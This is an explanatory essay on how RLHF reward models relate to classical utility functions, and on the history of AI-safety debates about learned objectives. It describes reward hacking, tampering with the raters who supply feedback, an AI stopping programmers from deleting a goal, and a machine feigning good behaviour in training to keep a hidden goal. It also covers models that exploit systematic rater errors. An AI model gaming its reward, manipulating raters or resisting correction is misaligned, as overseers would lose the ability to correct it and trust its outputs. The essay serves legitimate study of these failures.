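# Learned reward models as successors to hand-written utility functions

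## What is a utility function, and what is a learned reward model?

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Decision theorists use it to describe rational choice. Early writers on AI safety borrowed it to describe what a very capable machine might do. They imagined a system that works out which action leads to the highest utility and then takes that action. Developers of today's language models instead train a system by rewarding some outputs more than others. For much of that training, the reward comes from a reward model, a neural network that has learned from human judgments to score the system's outputs. Many warnings about utility functions are now applied to reward models, and how well they fit depends on how each works.

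### Choosing by expected utility

An agent rarely knows for certain what its action will lead to. Expected utility theory handles this by averaging. For each action a, take every outcome o that could follow, multiply its utility U(o) by its probability given that action, P(o|a), and add up the products. The rule of choice is then:

choose the action a that maximizes the sum over outcomes o of P(o|a)U(o)

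The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the arithmetic with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it means staying dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if it doesn't rain and 0 if it does. The expected utility is therefore 5 for taking the umbrella and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it, so the walker should take it.

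The numbers in a utility function carry more information than a ranking. Suppose the walker values the same three outcomes at 8 (dry and free), 4 (dry and encumbered) and 2 (wet). The order has not changed, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the choice. Whoever writes a utility function for a machine has to get the relative sizes of the gaps right as well as the order, for every outcome the machine could bring about.

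That is a heavy demand, because an explicit maximizer (an agent that computes expected utilities from such a function and acts on the result) has no other standard for judging outcomes. If the function assigns a high number to an outcome its author would hate, the agent treats that outcome as good.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Traditionally, a programmer writes the rule that assigns the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that nobody knows how to write such a rule for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, although people recognize a clean table when they see one. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed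 people pairs of one- to two-second video clips, asked which was better, and fitted a network to the answers. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

The version for language models is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats OpenAI's InstructGPT as the canonical recipe, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that system in detail. OpenAI began with GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text it receives, and trained it to imitate good answers that contractors wrote for about 13,000 prompts. The result was the starting policy. A policy is the system being trained, viewed as a rule that turns inputs into outputs.

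From there the procedure has four steps. First, the researchers had their models generate four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Second, a contractor ranked the answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The team chose about 40 contractors with a screening test, but the data was still noisy, since any two contractors agreed on roughly 73% of comparisons.

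The third step is to fit the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took a language model with six billion parameters, removed its last layer, and put in its place one that outputs a single number r(x,y) for a prompt x and an answer y. To connect these scores with human choices they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores:

P(y preferred to y') = sigmoid(r(x,y) − r(x,y'))

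The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1.1 gives about 75%, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimated chance that one beats the other.

Fitting means adjusting the network until its predicted probabilities match what people chose. For each comparison, the training program computes the probability that the current scores assign to the human's choice and takes its negative logarithm as a penalty. The penalty is about 0.29 if the preferred answer scores 1.1 higher than the rejected one, and about 1.39 if it scores 1.1 lower, in which case the program changes the network's parameters more. After many thousands of comparisons, the network can score any answer to any prompt, including answers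 no person has read. The method depends on this because people could never judge every output that a training run generates.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons reveal only the differences between a reward model's scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. (Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.) The gap between two scores gives the odds that a rater picks one answer over the other. An answer that nearly everyone finds very slightly better therefore gets a large gap, while one that is far better for half the raters and slightly worse for the other half gets a gap near zero. In a utility function, the size of a gap reflects how much better one outcome is than another, which pairwise choices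 between answers do not record.

The reward model predicted contractors' choices about as well as one could hope. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. These rates are close to the rate at which contractors agreed with one another.

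In the fourth step the policy trains against the reward model. It writes answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. No human judges anything at this stage. Because the score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want, developers add a brake:

maximize: expected reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

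KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from the starting policy's. For each answer the trained policy gives, we divide the answer's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the trained policy's answers, measured in nats. It is zero if the two policies are identical. If the starting policy answers a question with "yes" half the time and the trained policy always answers "yes", the divergence is the logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 nats.

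The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which used the same method to train a model to summarize Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores have some basis.

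The penalty also changes the ideal policy, which would otherwise always give the top-scoring answer. The new ideal keeps every answer that the starting policy could give, multiplies the probability of each by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and differ by 1.1 in score, the better-scoring one becomes three times as likely as the other when β is 1. When β is 0.1, it becomes about 60,000 times as likely, and the penalty has almost no effect. Real training runs only approximate this ideal, but depending on β, "maximizing reward" in RLHF can mean anything from a mild preference for higher-scoring answers to a near-exclusive preference for the top-scoring one.

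Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. It draws n answers from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's parameters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the resulting KL divergence from the original policy as log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 0.6 nats for n = 4, 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Each further nat takes far more samples than the last. Of all the methods in common use, this one looks most like the explicit maximizer, except that it chooses from a few answers the policy was already inclined to write.

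RLHF is now only one part of the training that turns a raw language model into a product. Lambert describes two others, imitation of good answers and a newer method that uses verifiable rewards. That method scores outputs with a program or against a known answer, for instance by checking whether code passes its tests. Developers also use language models to judge other language models' outputs. "Grader" here means whatever assigns the score, whether a reward model, a program, a language model or a person.

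### Goodhart effects, edge instantiation and tampering

Writers on explicit utility functions worried about what happens when a function's output doesn't match its intended purpose, and three of these worries come up repeatedly.

A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing a measure weakens the link between the measure and its purpose. Gao and colleagues quote the adage behind the name: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a call center's best staff may close the most calls per hour, but once the center pays by calls closed, staff may start hanging up on difficult customers.

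Edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring option to be an extreme case that the person who wrote the objective did not have in mind. Yudkowsky's wiki page *Edge instantiation*, which he last edited in 2016, describes a "weird extreme" at the edge of the space of solutions. Sorting flights by price alone gives a harmless example. The top result can have three stopovers and a night on an airport floor, because the search ranks flights only by price.

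Tampering means raising the score by changing the scoring mechanism, its inputs or the feedback it learns from. A taxi driver who rigs the meter or pays passengers for five-star ratings is tampering.

The same driver can also cheat with an accurate meter by taking a longer route. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well through an unintended solution without tampering with the scoring mechanism. The fault lies in the fare rule, which pays for distance when the passenger wanted to arrive. People in the field commonly use "reward hacking" for both kinds of cheating, which is unfortunate because a better fare rule would address only the detours, and rigging has to be prevented by making the meter tamper-proof. The two are harder to distinguish when the grader is a person, because an answer that misleads a rater doesn't tamper with any machinery but still puts a false comparison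 into the data for the next reward model.

### Where the two objects differ

In the classical discussions, a person writes the utility function and can read it, argue about it and find mistakes in it. A reward model is fitted to data. InstructGPT's had six billion parameters, fitted to rankings that contractors made by following the researchers' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues say these rankings reflect the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and don't claim that they represent human values more broadly. An error in such a model can come from a careless rater, an unrepresentative set of prompts or the way the network generalizes, and reading the parameters won't show which.

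The two also differ in what they score. A classical utility function scores an outcome, meaning a way the world could turn out, while a reward model scores an answer to a prompt. In the standard RLHF setup, as Lambert describes it, one prompt and one answer are a complete episode, and the answer has no effect on what comes next. For example, a reward model scores advice about a medicine on its text, before anyone has taken the medicine.

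The classical picture usually holds the utility function constant while the agent acts on it. Developers generally freeze a reward model while a policy trains against it, but they can pause training, collect comparisons of the new policy's outputs and fit the model again. Ouyang and colleagues describe this loop, although most of their comparisons came from policies that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues refitted the reward model continuously during training, which they report kept the system from exploiting the reward model's weak spots.

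The last difference is that an explicit maximizer needs its utility function every time it chooses, while a policy trained with RLHF can act without its reward model. The reward model's scores determine how the policy's parameters change during training, but developers can then deploy the policy by itself. Best-of-n sampling is the exception, because it uses the reward model to select each answer. Training might still produce a policy that aims for high scores, and researchers disagree about how likely that is. If the policy runs without the reward model, that aim would have to be in the policy's own parameters.

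## Why did researchers come to expect that AI objectives would be learned?

The writings of the first AI safety theorists mostly contradict the common claim that they expected programmers to write a machine's utility function by hand and were then surprised by machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential of them, rejected hand-written goals in 2001, and his well-known warning about a machine that covers the solar system with smiley faces concerns a goal acquired through training. He doubted that a machine could learn the right goal just by generalizing from examples that people had labeled.

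### Yudkowsky's proposals of 2001 and 2004

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described a design for a machine that would stay benevolent as it grew far more intelligent than its makers. Yudkowsky thought programmers would almost certainly make mistakes about what the machine should do, so it had to be able to learn what is right and to want its errors corrected. He even considered a system with no formal ethical theory, which would put hypothetical scenarios and real decisions to its programmers and generalize from their answers. He didn't expect anyone to build it quite that way, because programmers capable of designing it would have strong ethical ideas of their own.

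The design centers on what Yudkowsky called external reference semantics, in which the machine treats its highest goals as hypotheses about what is good that evidence can overturn. He contrasted this with a machine that is certain of three goals, G1, G2 and G3, and whose programmers want to delete G3. That machine predicts that it will pursue all three goals if it stops the programmers and only two if it doesn't, so it stops them. A machine that is unsure about G3 has a reason to accept the change, since the programmers may have information it lacks.

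The programmers' remarks serve as Bayesian evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, the machine assigns a 90% probability to an action being good and estimates that a programmer would condemn a good action only once in 10,000 cases. If we suppose that programmers condemn nine out of ten bad actions, a single objection lowers the probability that the action is good from 90% to about 0.1%. RLHF trains a policy directly on the reward model's score, whereas Yudkowsky's machine would use human judgments as evidence about what is actually good.

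He also saw how the scheme could fail. Without a very careful definition, the machine's goals would become stand-ins for whatever signals could adjust them. In one of his imagined dialogues, a machine concludes that its real goal is its programmer's satisfaction with its goal system and offers to rewire the programmer's brain. He described this tampering with the source of the feedback 16 years before the first deep-learning experiments with human comparisons.

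*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a machine should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and should act where those wishes agree. These wishes can differ from what people ask for. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not get him the diamond. Programmers would choose the procedure for working out what people would want, but the values would come from people's own minds. Yudkowsky described writing that procedure as an ordinary program as "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". He thought a generally intelligent AI would have to learn it, and he left open how.

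### Who reasoned from written-down objectives?

Explicit goals appear throughout the early literature, mostly in thought experiments. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) recounts one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI that exists only to compute pi may destroy humanity to remove threats and obtain more computing power. The goal is trivial because the argument is meant to cover almost any goal. Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro both held that a capable agent will usually have reason to protect itself and gather resources, whatever it is trying to achieve.

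Mathematicians also used utility functions to study ideal agents without specifying what those agents value. Marcus Hutter's theory of universal AI (2005), for example, describes an agent that learns about its environment and picks the action with the highest expected value. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives the usual justification for using utility functions, which is that they can express any preferences that are complete and transitive. This means that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes and never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Without those properties, there may be no best outcome to choose. The argument applies whether or not a programmer wrote the function, so a machine that had learned its preferences from conversations could have one too.

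Some researchers proposed short, explicit objectives. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that a machine would behave creatively if it sought observations it could learn to compress. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015) that such a machine would do better by building a device to encrypt very regular data. It could watch what looked like noise for a long time, then reveal the key to itself and suddenly be able to compress everything it had seen. This is a clear case of edge instantiation. Programmers also wrote reward rules by hand in ordinary reinforcement learning, and these rules were often good enough for video games with a built-in score.

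### The dispute over machines trained on happiness

In a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) of the University of Wisconsin proposed something much like a reward model. He rejected laws of the kind Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could search them for loopholes. He suggested first building fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what they had learned into a more intelligent machine, so that human happiness reinforced its behavior and unhappiness discouraged it. RLHF has the same two-part structure, although its reward model learns from people's choices rather than their expressions.

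Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list two years later. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes him as saying that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine, and that the plan would seem to work until the machine could replace people with them. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with smiley faces, writing that an AI trained to make humans smile might acquire a utility function that tiny smiley faces satisfy, and fill the solar system with them.

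Hibbard, in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), called this contradictory because it required a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. In an email, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he added that Yudkowsky was relying on specific examples, such as primitive neural networks, and had not shown a general problem.

Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Magical Categories* gave the fullest answer. It retold a story, which he admitted might not be true, about a neural network meant to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. The researchers trained the network on 100 photographs, and it classified another 100 correctly. It then failed the Pentagon's own tests, because all the tanks in the researchers' photographs had stood under cloudy skies and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky argued that an enormous number of different rules fit any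 set of labeled examples. If a machine has seen smiles, frowns, cats and boats, a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits those examples as well as one that doesn't. How the machine generalizes determines which rule it adopts, and people reject the smiley faces by drawing on values that may not show up in the examples.

His second objection applies even if the machine classifies every facial expression exactly as Hibbard would. A sufficiently powerful machine could still fix people's faces into permanent smiles. Better recognition would not prevent this, because a smile was only evidence of the outcome Hibbard wanted.

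Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on the charge of contradiction. In Hibbard's design, the recognizer is trained first and then hard-wired, so the machine it rewards can become much more intelligent than the recognizer. Such a machine could know that a molecular smiley face isn't a person and still be rewarded for making one. But Hibbard also expected future recognizers to outperform humans, and how well a strong network generalizes is an empirical question that can't be settled by counting the rules that fit the data. Critics pointed this out once language models could draw many such distinctions. The objection about fixing people's faces would apply even if the recognizer were perfect.

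Yudkowsky concluded that a solution had to go beyond both labeled examples and definitions written by humans. He had considered something like RLHF and thought it would fail, so it is misleading to say that he failed to foresee it or that he recommended it.

Hibbard (2012) eventually conceded a different mistake in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He says his machine would have modified humans to make them easier to satisfy. He credits Hutter and the researcher Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem, and calls the smiley-face argument moot. This error is close to Yudkowsky's second objection, since in both the machine raises its score by altering the people who supply it.

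He continued to think that machines should learn values, and by 2012 he had a better argument for it. Translation programs that learned statistically from large samples of real text had done better than programs based on rules written by expert linguists. He expected the same of values, because people describe their own values badly. His book cites an experiment in which men chose between photographs of two women and were sometimes secretly handed the one they had rejected. Many of them readily explained why they had preferred the photograph they were handed.

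Hibbard's new design has two stages. A first system only watches people, who talk with simpler AI assistants, and builds a model that predicts them. A second system acts in the world and evaluates possible futures by having the modeled people rate each one between 0 and 1. If it used the ratings of people as they would be in that future, it could raise the ratings by changing the people. Hibbard therefore uses the ratings of people as they are now, and he fixes the list of raters so that the system gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. He wrote the formula for combining the ratings by hand, but all of its inputs are learned. He proved that the first stage can be computed by searching all programs up to a certain length, but this search is not a practical way to model humanity.

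The paper won a safety prize from the Singularity Institute, Hibbard (2019) recalls in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*. The institute, which later became MIRI, had published both of Yudkowsky's proposals.

### From observed behavior to uncertain values

A more practical line of work had begun in mainstream machine learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behavior for a given reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, instead started with good behavior and looked for a reward that would explain it. Many rewards can explain the same behavior. If every outcome is worth zero, for instance, any behavior is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, with a penalty for large reward values. They tested the method on small simulated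 tasks. It gave researchers an algorithm for inferring objectives, but it needed a demonstrator who already did the task well.

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) connected learning with the theory of ideal agents. Dewey argued that an agent built to maximize reward will pursue the reward itself, and will change its environment to get more of it whether or not this serves the designers' purpose. His alternative, the value learner, starts with many candidate utility functions and a probability for each. Its rule of choice can be written as:

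choose the action a that maximizes the sum over futures h of P(h|a) × [the sum over utility functions U of P(U|h)U(h)]

Here h is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and P(U|h) is the probability the agent would assign to each utility function after that history. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that delivers a sandwich to either your home or your workplace. Suppose the drone thinks it 70% likely that you want the sandwich at work, and that a correct delivery has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0. Flying straight to work has an expected utility of 0.7. If the drone can first check your calendar, which shows for certain where you want the sandwich, and the delay reduces utility by 0.05, then checking first has an expected utility of 0.95. The agent therefore has a reason to find out what you want, which an agent maximizing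 a fixed reward lacks.

But someone still has to tell the agent what counts as evidence about the utility function. If the drone could write "at work" in your calendar and then treat the entry as proof, it could choose its own goal. Dewey had replaced hand-written values with a hand-written rule for learning them. Yudkowsky had worried about the same step in 2001.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this difficulty the value-loading problem and compared ways of solving it. Directly writing down a value as complex as human happiness seemed hopeless to him, because a definition that uses words like "enjoyment" must eventually be spelled out in terms a computer can process. He thought reinforcement learning would produce a machine that tried to maximize its reward signal. He found Dewey's kind of value learning more promising, though nobody knew how to make it work. His book brought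 the argument to a far wider audience than any of the earlier texts had.

Soares took up the problem the next year and asked what a learner would need in addition to data. A machine may understand its designers' intentions perfectly and have no motive to follow them, so it must also act on the values it learns. Soares also wanted a learner to notice when its examples leave an important question open, and to ask about it. Hibbard's recognizer, for example, would need to notice that every smile in its training data belonged to a living person and ask whether that matters. Another problem he raised is that a machine may learn its values in terms of one set of concepts and later find a better set for describing the world. It would then need a way to translate its values into the new concepts.

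### From argument to experiment

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind managed what none of this earlier work had, training a system on hard tasks, by asking much less of people. People only had to choose the better of two clips, without demonstrating the task or describing their values. They could do this even for a movement that no human could perform with a robot's body.

The team tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Most of these experiments had a true score, which the researchers hid from the system and used as a gold reward, the standard for checking the learned proxy reward. On the robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons generated automatically from the hidden score nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning. Comparisons made by people were between half as efficient and equally efficient as the automatic ones on most of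 these tasks. They worked better on a task with a four-legged robot, because the instructions told contractors to favor clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn.

The Atari results were more uneven. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the system learned several games reasonably well but never got past the first level of Q*bert, where short clips are confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a system trained on the real score, because random exploration rarely leads to overtaking a car and people gave credit for getting close. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the system did.

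Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviors for which no score existed. A simulated robot learned the backflip from 900 comparisons, and another learned to move forward on one leg from 800. To save effort, they trained several reward predictors and asked people about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start and never updated the predictor, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies went on indefinitely.

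Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) built a research program on learned reward models in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. For work that people can't judge unaided, they suggested using the same method to train assistants that help with the judging. Someone evaluating a fantasy novel, for example, might use one assistant to check the plot for contradictions and another to assess the prose. They assumed that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and they treated reward hacking as an open problem for reward models. By this point, safety researchers at a major laboratory were taking a learned objective as their starting point.

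The argument that values are too complex to write down had persuaded theorists long before 2017. It also influenced experimenters, since Christiano and colleagues cite Bostrom's concerns about machines with the wrong objectives as one motive for their work. But in 16 years the argument had led mostly to designs that nobody could build. Other researchers had already tried learning from comparisons on small problems, and Christiano and colleagues presented their main contribution as scaling it up to deep reinforcement learning. The argument explains why safety researchers were looking for such a method, but the method more likely spread because of the 2017 results, which showed developers who had never worried about superintelligence that an hour of someone's time could replace a reward function no one knew how to write.

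## How did the theorists of explicit utility functions respond to reward learning?

Researchers at MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, began preparing for machines with learned objectives a year before the 2017 experiments. They accepted that such machines were likely, but objected that human feedback is only evidence of what people want, so a system can learn the feedback perfectly and still get people's wishes wrong. By 2023, language models could judge everyday outcomes about as well as most people, which set off a long argument about whether MIRI had overestimated the problem.

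### MIRI's plan for machine learning

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveys eight research areas and names two obstacles: specifying the right kind of objective function, and building systems that stay safe even when the objective doesn't quite match what their operators intend. Such a mismatch is likely when a machine learns its objective from imperfect data. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk on this agenda for a general audience, states the agenda's premise that future systems with general intelligence may well share many qualities with the machine learning systems of the time.

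Several of the eight areas deal with failures of a learned objective. Work on "conservative concepts" would train classifiers to leave out highly unusual examples, so that a machine that had learned about smiles from photographs of people would not count a molecular smiley face as a smile. "Mild optimization" would have a system stop once it had done reasonably well. "Informed oversight" concerns people who must grade a system that knows more than they do. For example, someone scoring short stories may give full marks to a plagiarized one because they have never read the original.

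### What behavior can't reveal

Ng and Russell had already found that many different rewards can explain the same behavior. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that the problem gets worse once we admit that people make mistakes. They describe a person's behavior with the equation

p(R) = π

Here R is a reward function that represents what the person wants, p is a planner (the person's way of turning wants into actions), and π is the resulting policy. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

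A choice between two drinks shows the difficulty. Suppose Anna can have tea or coffee and always takes tea. She may value tea at 1 and coffee at 0 and choose well, value coffee at 1 and tea at 0 and reliably choose the worse drink, or not care and take tea out of habit. All three accounts predict tea every time, so watching her choose again won't show which is right. But someone who wants to please her should bring tea on the first account, coffee on the second, and either on the third.

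Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this doesn't solve the problem. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Suppose a sensible account of Anna consists of a planner p and a reward R. Flipping the sign of the reward and having the planner seek low values instead of high ones adds only a few symbols and leaves the predictions unchanged. A program that contains p and R can also compute Anna's policy, so a short addition turns it into an account in which she wants nothing and just carries out that policy. These absurd accounts are therefore never much more complex than the sensible one, and may even be simpler, because they don't have to separate her goals from her mistakes. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how rational people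 are, which observation alone can't supply.

RLHF makes an assumption of this kind. The Bradley-Terry formula treats the answer that a contractor is more likely to pick as the better one. A contractor who valued every answer at −r and tended to pick the worse one would produce the same data. Nobody believes this about contractors, and people successfully guess each other's wishes using similar assumptions, so developers can still train useful reward models despite the theorem. But a machine can't learn which human choices are mistakes just by collecting more choices.

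Armstrong still wanted an explicit utility function, but he planned to assemble it from people's own judgments. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* describes his plan, which starts from "partial preferences", simple judgments that A is better than B, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. People also have preferences about their preferences, so his procedure sorts the judgments into levels and combines them from the top down, updating itself after each level. The result would eventually be a utility function over whole histories of the world.

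### Yudkowsky and Christiano on human supervision

Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments, also proposed a way to train systems on questions whose answers are too hard for people to judge. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person answers a hard question by breaking it into parts and handing these to copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to answer as this whole team would, and repeat the process with the new assistant, so that each assistant learns from a team more capable than itself.

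In 2018, MIRI published Yudkowsky's critique of the plan, with Christiano's replies inserted. Overall, Yudkowsky complained that he could see no "concrete setup and consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" that would make it work. Whenever Christiano resolved one difficulty, it seemed to Yudkowsky that the answer made another worse. Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person, but he did not think this held for a system trained by reinforcement learning to win the person's approval. He also thought that an imitation good enough to preserve both intelligence and decency under strange conditions was a huge thing to ask for.

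He also worried that testing can show that an output does what we asked but not that it does nothing else. For example, it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to send phone signals.

Christiano's side answered that developers would never have to make a very powerful system safe all at once, because at every step the system in training would be only slightly more capable than the safe systems already supervising it. Yudkowsky's sympathizers doubted that the first step was possible, since even the first assistant would have to be a powerful learner and might already have picked up aims of its own. Language models have since become far better at imitating people than Yudkowsky seemed to expect, so he looks too pessimistic about imitation. But this doesn't show whether systems would still behave well after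 many rounds of Christiano's procedure.

Yudkowsky argued more directly against learning from human ratings in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued that raters make systematic errors, which a good learner can pick up. The more accurately a model learns the ratings, the more of these errors it learns, so it misrepresents what the raters want.

It matters that the errors are systematic because such errors can make a reward model rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose every rater would prefer the correct answer if they knew which it was. If they do know but click the wrong button 20% of the time at random, the correct answer wins 80% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula puts its score about 1.4 above the other's. The gap is smaller than it should be, but the order is right. Now suppose the wrong answer sounds so confident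 that it fools 60% of raters. The reward model learns to score it about 0.4 higher than the correct one, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't correct the error.

If raters are biased, a system that searches for high scores will favor cases they judge wrongly. Yudkowsky concludes that perfectly maximizing what raters reward would kill them. That outcome would require a far more powerful optimizer than anything developers had trained with RLHF in 2022. His claim about errors requires only that raters be biased, and experimenters have since measured how often trained models mislead raters.

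Christiano agreed that RLHF has serious limits, but in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) he defended his work on it as a first step. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people evaluate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train it to do well on those evaluations. This could fail because consequences are hard to evaluate, or because a system behaves well until it can do irreversible harm. But he thought researchers would struggle to work on those problems without a working version of the simple method, and that better ways of helping evaluators would build on it. Some critics said RLHF had mainly made AI products more useful and so sped up a dangerous technology. Christiano thought this effect was modest, since developers would soon have adopted similar methods anyway.

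Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree about nearly every flaw in RLHF and still disagree about whether to work on it. Christiano expected researchers to have time to find the failures and improve the method, whereas Yudkowsky expected the first really dangerous failure to leave no chance to correct it.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That October, a forum post titled *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argued that its abilities should make MIRI more optimistic. Matthew Barnett distinguished between a machine that understands human values and one that gives us a usable function for them. The first might lie about our values or stay silent. With a usable function, we can describe an outcome and reliably learn how good it is. Barnett claimed that MIRI had expected it to be hard both to build such a function and to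 make a machine pursue outcomes that the function rates highly. He thought GPT-4 had come close to solving the first problem, at least in text, because it answered ethical questions about as sensibly as an ordinary person. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that alignment is easy.

Barnett supported this with MIRI's old writings. In the 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who wishes for their mother to be farther from the center of a burning building, and a device that grants the wish by throwing her out. Yudkowsky says that a safe wish would have to include all the judgments you would make, which Barnett took to mean the judgments of an ordinary person. Soares warned in his paper on value learning that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia*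 where Mickey Mouse has a broom fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI, and his first explanation was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

Barnett also quoted an article by Yudkowsky on "fully updated deference". In it, Yudkowsky asks for a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the universe's true value, and he reports that as of 2017 every formal proposal had quickly failed. He was replying to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which wanted machines to be uncertain about human preferences. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the complaint about this approach with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color and is unsure only which color that is.

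Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Yudkowsky wrote that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would give a thumbs-up. He said the hard part was getting the right values into the machine's own preferences, and that he had stressed the complexity of those values because it determines how much has to be put there. Soares pointed out that his paper had already separated understanding people's intentions from acting on them. He also denied that GPT-4's answers were in a form that could safely guide a superintelligent optimizer.

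Bensinger asked what GPT-4 added, since a short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good. One commenter objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision and share everything it knows.

The thread also discussed why caring should be harder to produce than understanding. Bensinger answered that reality "bites back" against false beliefs. A machine that reasons badly about human psychology will probably also make mistakes in economics and biology, which training will correct, but a machine with the wrong values can still predict the stars perfectly. The commenter 1a3orn replied that developers choose what training punishes. If half the training examples reward good conduct, training penalizes bad conduct just as much as false beliefs. Bensinger then described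 a machine that wants only to calculate digits of pi but believes that doing what its developers reward will help it do so. It would behave well throughout training, so nothing would correct its goal. 1a3orn was unconvinced because the argument assumes that training produces such a goal in the first place, and developers control what they reinforce.

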